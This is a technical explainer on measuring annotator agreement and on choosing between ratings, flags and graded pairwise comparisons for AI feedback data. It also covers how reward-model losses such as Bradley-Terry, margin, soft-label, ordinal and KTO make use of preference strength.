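If we replace the grades with a flag for serious and severe outputs, plain kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.78, which makes the flag look far more reliable than the grades. But weighted kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.78, which makes it look less reliable, even though the annotators' perceptions are the same. Three of their four disagreements disappear because both grades are on the same side of the threshold, and plain kappa had counted each of those as a complete disagreement.

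Agreement between annotators can rise when rating categories are merged. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether 100 AI-written descriptions of a user's intent were a good, decent or bad match for a human-written one. The two agreed on 66% of the descriptions, with a kappa of 0.48. Merging "good" and "decent" raised agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.60, though the researchers acknowledge that the merger itself accounts for part of the rise.

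### Why rare violations lower kappa

Both flags in the table have 90% raw agreement, but kappa is lower for the one that marks only severe outputs. When flags are rare, two raters will agree on most outputs just by leaving them unflagged, so kappa corrects more for chance agreement.

Kappa can fall sharply when violations are rare, even if the raters are just as skilled. Suppose each of two raters catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent. If half the outputs are violations, the raters agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If one output in 100 is a violation, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is only 0.13. In the second batch, only 15% of each rater's flags are real violations, and the two raters' false alarms mostly fall on different outputs. The low kappa reflects how unreliable a single flag is in that batch, so it is a poor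 measure of the raters' skill.

*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote of human annotators. Kappa averaged 0.79 across the labels for model responses. It was only 0.63 for whether a response was relevant, despite high raw agreement, because nearly all responses were relevant. For the severity of harm in the dataset's items, GPT-4o matched the majority 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. These figures don't show how well individual people agree with each other, since a majority vote is steadier than one person's judgment.

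Kappa therefore depends on the sample as well as the raters. Ferrao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 for safe/harmful labels from six university students. The researchers chose prompts that a classifier had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful, so the students saw few easy cases. The same students would probably have agreed more on a mixture of obviously harmless and obviously harmful prompts.

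### Slips, strictness and values

Kappa combines several kinds of disagreement that need different remedies. One is the slip, where a rater would give a different grade on another occasion. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked online workers to rate how positive or negative English words and phrases were, from −4 to 4. They showed 180 of the terms twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases, the same worker's second rating differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points, and the inconsistency grew with the time between ratings.

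Raters also differ in strictness. In all four of Ana and Ben's disagreements, Ben gave the higher grade. If Ben has slightly lower thresholds than Ana for "minor" and "serious", the two may perceive the outputs identically and rank them the same way.

The third source is a real difference in preferences or values, as between the two pork tasters. Annotators may disagree only about whether frank advice on drug doses saves lives or encourages drug use.

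Developers can distinguish slips, differences in strictness, and differences in values. They can detect slips by having raters judge the same items again. If one rater's scores are consistently higher or lower than others' across all outputs, that suggests a difference in strictness. If the disagreement depends on the topic and persists when the same people judge again, it probably reflects values. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of slips, and a statistical correction can remove differences in strictness. Neither resolves a difference in values, because the average then depends on whom the developer hired.

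### Estimating a rater's strictness

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, corrected for strictness on a large scale. Their method, the many-facet Rasch model, is an extension of the latent-score model that gives each rater a strictness parameter. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting it was and whether it called for violence. If $p_k$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the label $k$ on question $i$, the model is

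$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - r_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the comment's hatefulness, and $\delta_i$ is how hateful a comment must be to score highly on that question. The term $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching label $k$ from the one below, and $r_j$ is the rater's strictness. A rater with a high $r_j$ rarely gives the top labels, which makes them harsh when marking exams but tolerant when rating hate speech, where higher labels mean more hateful.

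A yes/no version shows how the model can separate the rater from the comment. If we fold the question's difficulty into $\theta$, rater A says yes with odds of $e^{\theta - r_A}$ and rater B with odds of $e^{\theta - r_B}$. The probability that only A says yes, divided by the probability that only B does, is then

$$\frac{e^{\theta - r_A}}{e^{\theta - r_B}} = e^{r_B - r_A}.$$

If raters A and B read the same comments, and A alone flags 30 of them while B alone flags 10, A is stricter than B by about ln 3, or 1.1. This difference doesn't depend on how hateful the comments were, because hatefulness cancels out when the two raters are compared.

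Measuring how strict each rater is requires overlap between raters. Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 online workers label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker saw 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set that ran from supportive to genocidal. Four workers reviewed each ordinary comment, in varying combinations, so even workers with no comments in common were linked through other workers. The design also ensured that every worker saw the full range of severity, because a worker with an unusually nasty batch could otherwise look strict.

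The resulting hate scores had a reliability of 94%, so real differences between comments accounted for 94% of their variance. The spread of the true scores was therefore about four times the typical error (the square root of 0.94/0.06). The researchers consider this enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight in their theory. The estimates of the workers' strictness were equally reliable.

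With this method, raters must be consistent enough for one number to describe how strict each rater is, but they don't need to agree with each other. Kennedy and colleagues argue that two raters with very different strictness should disagree, and that kappa is the wrong target because high agreement can simply mean the raters share a bias. But the model assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything. Someone who is strict about slurs against one group and relaxed about slurs against another doesn't fit it, so developers who use fit statistics to find careless workers may also discard people with unusual values.

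### Agreement in current datasets

Three datasets from Nvidia allow a rough comparison of ratings with graded comparisons. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) contains graded comparisons of the same answers, with three strengths of preference in each direction and no option for a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale for more than 40,000 new pairs, with over 6,400 annotators.

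| Dataset | Judgment | Weighted kappa before filtering | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness rating, 0–4 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded comparison | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded comparison | | 0.890 |

Before filtering, agreement is nearly the same for the two formats. The kappas aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different scales and the 0.465 is from an early stage when the guidelines were still unclear. But they offer little support for the view that people agree much more easily on comparisons than on ratings.

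A kappa of 0.89 after filtering isn't evidence that two new annotators would agree that well, because the filtering selects for agreement. For each item, the developers collected up to five judgments, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the item if those three still differed by more than two points. For the HelpSteer2 comparisons, they also dropped the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero. If five annotators chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping those three would give a kappa of 1 even though the judgments contained no information. Real annotators don't choose at random, though, and removing careless ones does improve data.

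Rare cases also affect agreement on some of the other HelpSteer2 ratings. Annotators initially agreed much less about coherence (0.17) than about helpfulness, and filtering raised the coherence figure only to 0.43. The answers averaged 3.6 out of 4 for coherence, so annotators had few incoherent answers to agree on.

Graded comparisons also bring back personal habits in using the scale. Although a rater's generosity cancels out when they choose between two answers, a tendency to say "much better" still affects the grade. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor mostly chose "better", while those from the contractor handling non-English languages gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its staff to give firmer judgments, although easier prompts in the second group could also explain the difference.

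Safety datasets are harder to compare because they define their levels differently. Ferrao and colleagues used four levels: "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". A request for an insult about someone's hairy back received the top label. The scale therefore measures how sure the annotator is, rather than how bad the harm would be. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, and the researchers collapsed the scale to safe/harmful for training.

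*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) grades harm by severity. People can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm requires professionals or the authorities, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. Annotators and an AI system jointly labeled 265,000 question-answer pairs, which the researchers credit with improving consistency. But if people see the AI's suggestion before deciding, their agreement no longer reflects independent judgments. A classifier trained on these labels reached 93% accuracy for safe/unsafe and 85% for severity. This suggests that severity levels are harder to reproduce than the safe/unsafe label, though a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure agreement between people.

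### Best-worst scaling

Showing annotators several items at once yields more information from each comparison. In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

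Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a −4 to 4 rating scale, using 3,207 words and short phrases and more than 64,000 annotations for each method. To measure split-half reliability, they randomly divided the annotations into two halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only about 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95.

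The gap was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. For single words, it was 0.98 with best-worst scaling and 0.96 with ratings. This matters for AI oversight because a model's answers are more complicated than single words or short phrases. Licht and colleagues cite several studies in which pairwise comparisons also ranked texts more reliably than direct ratings did.

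But the experiment counted annotations, not the time they took. Each best-worst annotation requires the worker to read four items and make two choices, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure the extra effort. Reading four single words takes a moment, while reading four long answers about medication could take fifteen minutes. As with pairwise comparisons, the scores also don't show whether the best item is acceptable.

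### When ratings and comparisons conflict

If ratings and comparisons measured the same latent score, the answer that wins a comparison should usually also have the higher rating. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* by collecting ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons, with ties allowed, for the same answers from a small language model. The ratings and comparisons matched for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 42% of the 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

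The two formats conflicted in about 60% of the human-judged pairs, but most of those conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other named a winner. In 14.2%, the formats named opposite winners. When both formats named a winner, they named the same one about two thirds of the time. Overall agreement was still weak, with a kappa of only 0.11, because the formats matched in about 40% of pairs and would have matched in 33% by chance.

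Ordinary noise, rather than the difference in format, may explain much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's choices with the consensus of three others, all using the comparison format. They agreed 62.7% of the time, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Scored by the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. The procedures behind the two figures weren't identical, but the figures suggest that people disagree across formats about as much as they do within one.

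Some evidence suggests that rating and comparing also direct attention to different things. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the one packed with information and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them separately marked the packed answer down for not following the instructions. The researchers then trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. That clear advantage disappeared when people judged by rating, where the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained model 5.0, a difference well within chance for 553 test prompts.

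The HelpSteer2 annotators were far more consistent. They rated both answers and then compared them, and the difference in ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. Seeing their own ratings first probably helped, as did the filtering. Even so, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a clear overall preference, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the form had no tie option. Three annotators who picked "slightly better" at random would all choose the same side a quarter of the time, and more often when developers keep the three most similar judgments out of four or five.

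### Seven tasks, scored or compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran a cleaner test, mostly on questions with known answers. They recruited 100 online workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker either to enter numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to see the questions in pairs and choose the one with the larger answer. The researchers then turned each worker's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

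The group published the results again in a longer paper, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, with some different figures.

| Task | Error when comparing / scoring (2014) | Error when comparing / scoring (2015) | Median seconds, comparing / scoring (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
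| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |

The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their error rates measure how often workers disagreed with each other. In the 2014 figures, comparing has a lower error rate than scoring on every task, by a large margin for city distances and a very small one for taglines. In the 2015 figures, it does so on six of the seven tasks, and its advantage for city distances shrinks to three points. The two tasks without correct answers are the most like judging an AI's output, and in the later figures comparing does better on one and scoring on the other.

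Workers also finished the comparison version faster, with scoring taking 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. But these times are for a whole task, and workers who answer questions in pairs give fewer answers, so the times don't show how long a single judgment takes.

The results are consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Z$ is computed only from $Y$, then $Z$ can't contain more information about the truth than $Y$ does. This applies to comparisons computed from scores, but a person who compares two things directly makes a new observation. Someone may have no idea how many miles New York is from Los Angeles and still know that it is closer to Boston. Differences in strictness can't explain the results, because the researchers compared each worker's numbers only with that worker's other numbers. A worker who inflates every estimate would still get the order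 right.

A comparison carries less information, so fewer errors per judgment don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues therefore combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers in each format and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, then calculated the average squared error. For city distances, comparisons had about half the error (0.168 against 0.330). They did modestly better for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two formats were about equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

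The study's most striking result, on city distances, is also its least secure, because the figures don't fit together well. In both papers, the combined scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.085 with the truth. Workers who order 80% of pairs correctly, as the 2015 error rate implies, should have a tau of about 0.6. An error rate of 46% would give 0.08. Both figures could still be right, since the error rates cover only consecutive questions.

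### A theorem with a wide gap

The 2014 paper also tried to work out when comparing beats scoring. Suppose there are $d$ items with true scores between $-B$ and $B$, and a budget of $n$ judgments. Scores have noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and comparisons have noise $\sigma_o$ in the perceived difference. Theorem 1 concerns the minimax risk, the squared error of the best possible method in the worst case. For scores, the risk per item is exactly

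$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n},$$

which is the variance of an average of $n/d$ scores. For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and for large enough $n$, it lies between

$$0.0008\,h\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{h^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad h = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right].$$

The factor $h$ is small when the best and worst items are far apart.

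These limits are too loose to guide a real decision. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, so that the best item beats the worst 98% of the time, $h$ is 0.022. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and an advantage for scores only when they are less than 0.5% as noisy. It doesn't settle which is better between those limits. Even in the most favorable case, when $h$ approaches its maximum of 1/4, the theorem leaves the choice open if scores are between 0.014 and 8.9 times as noisy as comparisons.

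In 2015, Shah and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models that includes Thurstone's and Bradley-Terry, error shrinks at the same rate for ratings and comparisons as judgments are added. Which format is better therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the scores, not on the number of items or judgments. A developer can measure the noise in a small pilot and apply the answer to a large project. The exact boundary between the conditions that favor each format remained an open question.

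The paper also shows that the error depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they compare every answer with one fixed answer, the total squared error grows like $d^2/n$, the same as when they cover all pairs. If they compare each answer only with the next one in a chain, it can grow at least as fast as $d^3/n$, because errors accumulate along the chain. This supports the anchored comparisons described earlier, at least when the fixed answer is close enough in quality to the others that the verdicts aren't all the same.

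### How noisy a score must be before a flag wins

For flags against scores, the best-case boundary is easy to derive. A score with noise $\sigma_c$ has a Fisher information of $1/\sigma_c^2$. A flag based on a perception with noise $\sigma_f$ keeps at most 64% ($2/\pi$) of that perception's information, when the answer lies exactly at the threshold. The flag is therefore better if

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_f^2} > \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_f} > \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \approx 1.25.$$

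A yes-or-no flag at the ideal threshold carries more information than a numeric score only if asking for a number makes the rater at least 25% noisier. The rater must be 1.5 times as noisy if the answer is one standard deviation from the threshold, and 2.8 times as noisy if it is two. If the same perception produces both the flag and the score, the noise is equal and the score carries more information.

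If a flag takes a fraction $t$ of the time needed for a score, the developer can collect $1/t$ flags in the time one score takes, and the ratio becomes $\sqrt{t\pi/2}$. When a flag takes half as long as a score, the ratio is 0.89, so flagging at the ideal threshold does better than scoring even if a flag is slightly noisier than a score. This assumes that the extra flags come from independent judgments.

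The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for comparisons. If a rater scores two answers separately, with independent errors, the difference between the scores has a variance of $2\sigma_c^2$. A direct comparison of two closely matched answers keeps 64% of the information in the perceived difference, so it is more informative than separate scores only if judging side by side removes at least 36% of the variance.

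We can roughly check this against the seven tasks by treating all pairs within a task as equally difficult and converting error rates into noise. Using the 2015 figures, direct comparison removed about 62% of the variance for circles, 57% for piano notes, 36% for spelling mistakes, 28% for ages and 22% for city distances. This matches the combined estimates for piano notes, where comparisons did better, and for spelling, where the two formats did equally well. It doesn't match those for city distances, where comparisons did much better. Using the 2014 error rate of 46% would raise the reduction for city distances to 99%.

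## Training a reward model on graded comparisons

Developers train a reward model on raters' comparisons of pairs of answers. Training adjusts the model in small steps to lower the average loss, a number that is high when the model's scores disagree with the raters and low when they agree. The choice of loss therefore determines what the model learns when a rater chooses "significantly better" rather than "slightly better". The usual loss treats these two ratings the same, so the model learns nothing from the difference.

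### The Bradley-Terry loss

If $\Delta$ is the gap between two answers' scores, the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the first is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the rater's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}.$$

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the clear painkiller answer 0.4 and the curt one 0.9, and a rater prefers the clear one. The gap Δ is −0.5, so the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. The size of the loss's slope is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, or 0.62. Training raises the clear answer's score and lowers the curt answer's in proportion to this slope. If one step moved each score by 0.62, they would land at 1.02 and 0.28, and the loss would fall to 0.39. In practice the step changes the network's weights, which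 also moves the scores of similar answers, so the model learns to score answers no rater has seen.

The push to widen the gap between the two answers' scores weakens as the gap grows, to 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, but it never reaches zero. If a pair has only one verdict, the loss has no minimum, so a gap of 10 always gives a lower loss than a gap of 5. The loss has a minimum only if some raters disagree. If 99 in 100 prefer the clear answer, for example, the best gap is 4.6. Most datasets keep one verdict per pair, so the size of the gap depends on how consistent the verdicts on similar pairs are and on when developers stop training. Lambert reports that they usually stop after a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

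### Four ways to use the strength of a preference

Developers have tried several changes to this loss. One is to subtract a margin $m$ from the gap, which gives $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. Stronger preferences get larger margins, so the model must separate the two answers further before the loss becomes small. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) tested margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better", as well as a set one third as large.

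A scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by the strength $m$, giving $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which amounts to showing the model a "significantly better" pair three times. If 60 raters call one answer significantly better and 40 call the other slightly better, the plain loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is ln(60/40), or 0.4. The scaled loss gives the 60 judgments triple weight, so it is lowest when $\Delta$ is ln(180/40), or 1.5.

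Soft labels replace the verdict with a probability $p$:

$$L = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of $p$ for the four strengths. This loss has its minimum at $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.9 for "significantly better" and 1.1 for "slightly better".

In all three methods, the developer has to pick the numbers. Ordinal regression learns them instead. It applies the latent-score model with cut-points to the gap between two answers, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the level the rater chose:

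$$L = -\log\left[\sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta)\right],$$

where $\zeta_{\text{lower}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{upper}}$ are the borders of that level. Training adjusts the cut-points along with the reward model.

The table shows how each loss treats one "slightly better" and one "significantly better" pair. The number in brackets is the push on the gap, positive if training widens it and negative if training narrows it. The ordinal row assumes cut-points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

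| Loss | Slightly better, gap 1 | Significantly better, gap 1 | Slightly better, gap 3 | Significantly better, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 (+0.27) | 0.31 (+0.27) | 0.05 (+0.05) | 0.05 (+0.05) |
| Margin (1 and 3) | 0.69 (+0.50) | 2.13 (+0.88) | 0.13 (+0.12) | 0.69 (+0.50) |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | 0.31 (+0.27) | 0.94 (+0.81) | 0.05 (+0.05) | 0.15 (+0.14) |
| Soft label (0.75 and 0.95) | 0.56 (+0.02) | 0.36 (+0.22) | 0.80 (−0.20) | 0.20 (0.00) |
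| Ordinal | 1.41 (0.00) | 1.70 (+0.82) | 2.24 (−0.74) | 0.47 (+0.38) |

The losses aren't comparable between rows, because the ordinal model has to predict one of seven levels and the others only a winner. The pushes are more informative. The plain, margin and scaled losses can only widen the gap between two scores, so they can't correct a model that has separated two answers too far. Soft labels and ordinal regression can also narrow the gap, as they do when a rater says "slightly better" and the model's gap is 3.

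### What became of the margin

In *Llama 2*, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs that raters had found easy to separate, and larger margins helped more. The margin also shifted the distribution of the scores, and the researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. Meta dropped the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit had diminished as the data grew. The raters for Llama 3 still recorded four strengths of preference, but Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers merged the top two and discarded the rest.

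Margins may help least on the pairs with the largest margins. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated the strength of each preference instead of asking raters for it. On the strongest preferences, a margin alone helped only slightly, because the model already separated those answers widely without one. Soft labels helped more by keeping the model from fitting these easy pairs too fast, and combining them with a margin worked best. A margin did improve the reward model when applied to all the data.

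### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A developer with ratings can train the reward model on them directly, using regression. The model predicts the rating, and the loss is the squared error. If it predicts 2.5 for an answer that raters gave 4, the loss is 2.25, and training raises the prediction until it reaches 4. The model's scores keep the meaning of the raters' scale, but the method treats the ratings as cardinal, so the gap between 1 and 2 counts the same as the gap between 3 and 4.

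HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference cover the same answers, which allowed the first fair test of regression versus Bradley-Terry training. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model must score the better answer higher. They also tried regression followed by training on comparisons.

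| Loss | Trained on one kind of data | Trained after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded. The near tie between regression and the scaled loss supports this. The 1.2-point advantage of the scaled loss over the plain one is less certain. For each row, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the best result. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of roughly half a point, and picking the best of up to a dozen results adds to the uncertainty.

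They attribute the advantage to how the losses treat mistakes. If raters call an answer much better and the model already prefers it by a gap of 1, the margin loss is still 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss, so training with the margin loss may change a ranking the model had right. If the model has the pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. The scaled loss puts more weight on serious errors and less on slight preferences, where raters make most of their mistakes.

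But making better use of preference strength did not clearly improve the language models that Wang and colleagues trained next. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same losses directly to the language model, without a reward model. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard test, with an uncertainty of nearly three points either way. On AlpacaEval 2.0 they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with a standard error of about 1.7.

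Collecting real comparisons mattered more. When the researchers derived the pairs from the ratings, DPO scored 47.7 on Arena Hard and 32.6 on AlpacaEval. The derived pairs also did not improve a reward model that had already learned from the ratings (92.9%, against 93.0% before), while the real comparisons raised its score to 93.7%. This fits the earlier finding that comparing two things provides information that scoring each one separately does not.

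The raters' written explanations of their choices were the most detailed feedback, but training on them gave the worst result. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1%, against 90.0% for a version that only named the better answer. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 pairs and the explanations followed no fixed form, so a larger and more structured set might do better.

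The two kinds of reward model also differ in what their scores mean. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer can keep every answer that a regression model scores above 3, but Bradley-Terry scores are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

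### Training on a thumb

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without comparing it to another. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model directly on these ratings. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

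Like DPO, KTO measures an answer's implied reward by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. DPO compares the implied rewards of two answers. KTO compares one answer's reward with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. The loss is

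$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}}\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_{\text{down}}\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] & \text{for a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to the reward, and the weights $\lambda$ let developers count rare thumbs-down clicks more heavily. With both weights at 1, an answer whose scaled reward $\beta(r - z_0)$ is 1 has a loss of 0.27 if the user liked it and 0.73 if not.

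KTO's loss uses the probability itself, not its logarithm, so examples that are very hard for the model to fit have little effect on training. If a user liked an answer whose scaled reward is −4, the gradient with respect to that reward has a magnitude of 0.02, compared with 0.98 under a logarithmic loss. This protects the model from accidental clicks, but it also slows learning from correct labels that contradict the model's current behavior. A thumbs-down is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the answer was poor or that the question was hopeless. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

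Reward models can also learn from answers one at a time, even when raters compared them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes classifiers that predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison. On prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, these classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, although quality was measured with another reward model rather than by people.

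### Why finer labels should generalize better

Liu and colleagues prove that graded comparisons have a statistical advantage over plain ones. They convert each verdict to a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and train with the soft-label loss. The proof depends on an assumption about the raters, which they call the wisdom of the crowd:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{pair}] = P(\text{a random person prefers the first answer}).$$

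Averaged over raters, the labels must equal the share of people who prefer the first answer.

Suppose that share is 80%. With plain comparisons, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0, so the variance is 0.16. If raters can also choose "same" (0.5), then 60% might say "better" and 40% "same". The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. On a five-level scale, 80% might say "slightly better" (0.75) and 20% "better" (1), which lowers the variance to 0.01. On average, the labels are now much closer to 0.8, the number that the model should learn.

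To turn this into a theorem about learning, Liu and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. For a dataset of $n$ pairs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward model in the class satisfies

$$\text{true loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\,\text{Rad}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They show that $\text{Rad}_n$ is never larger with graded labels than with binary ones. This is because, under the assumption, a binary label behaves like a graded label followed by a biased coin toss. For example, a rater whose graded label would be 0.75 picks the first answer 75% of the time. The toss leaves the average unchanged but adds noise, which a flexible model can waste capacity fitting.

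The theorem lowers an upper bound on the error, which doesn't establish how far the error itself falls. A bigger concern is the assumption that labels average to the share of people who prefer an answer. Liu and colleagues present this as no stricter than the assumption behind ordinary Bradley-Terry training, but it is much harder to meet with graded labels. A plain choice by a randomly selected person has the right average automatically, whereas graded labels have it only if raters use "slightly better" for pairs on which about three quarters of people agree. Almost everyone prefers the clear painkiller answer to the curt one, so the correct label is close to 1. But the difference is small, and most raters would naturally call it slight. The average label would then be about 0.75 instead of 0.99, and adding raters wouldn't correct it. A rater's habit of giving strong or mild verdicts would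 also break the assumption.

Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This would give the label a definite meaning, but raters would have to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. The resulting scores would measure agreement with less noise, but they still wouldn't measure how much better one answer is.

The researchers simulated the raters, so their experiments don't test the assumption. They took the "true" share for each pair from a strong reward model and drew labels that matched it on average. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, five times each.

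| Labels | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties as a third level. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the four kinds of label differed by less than a point. The binary labels in the simulation were also noisy. The researchers scaled the shares so that about half of the three-level labels would be ties, which implies that about a quarter of the binary labels favored the less popular answer.

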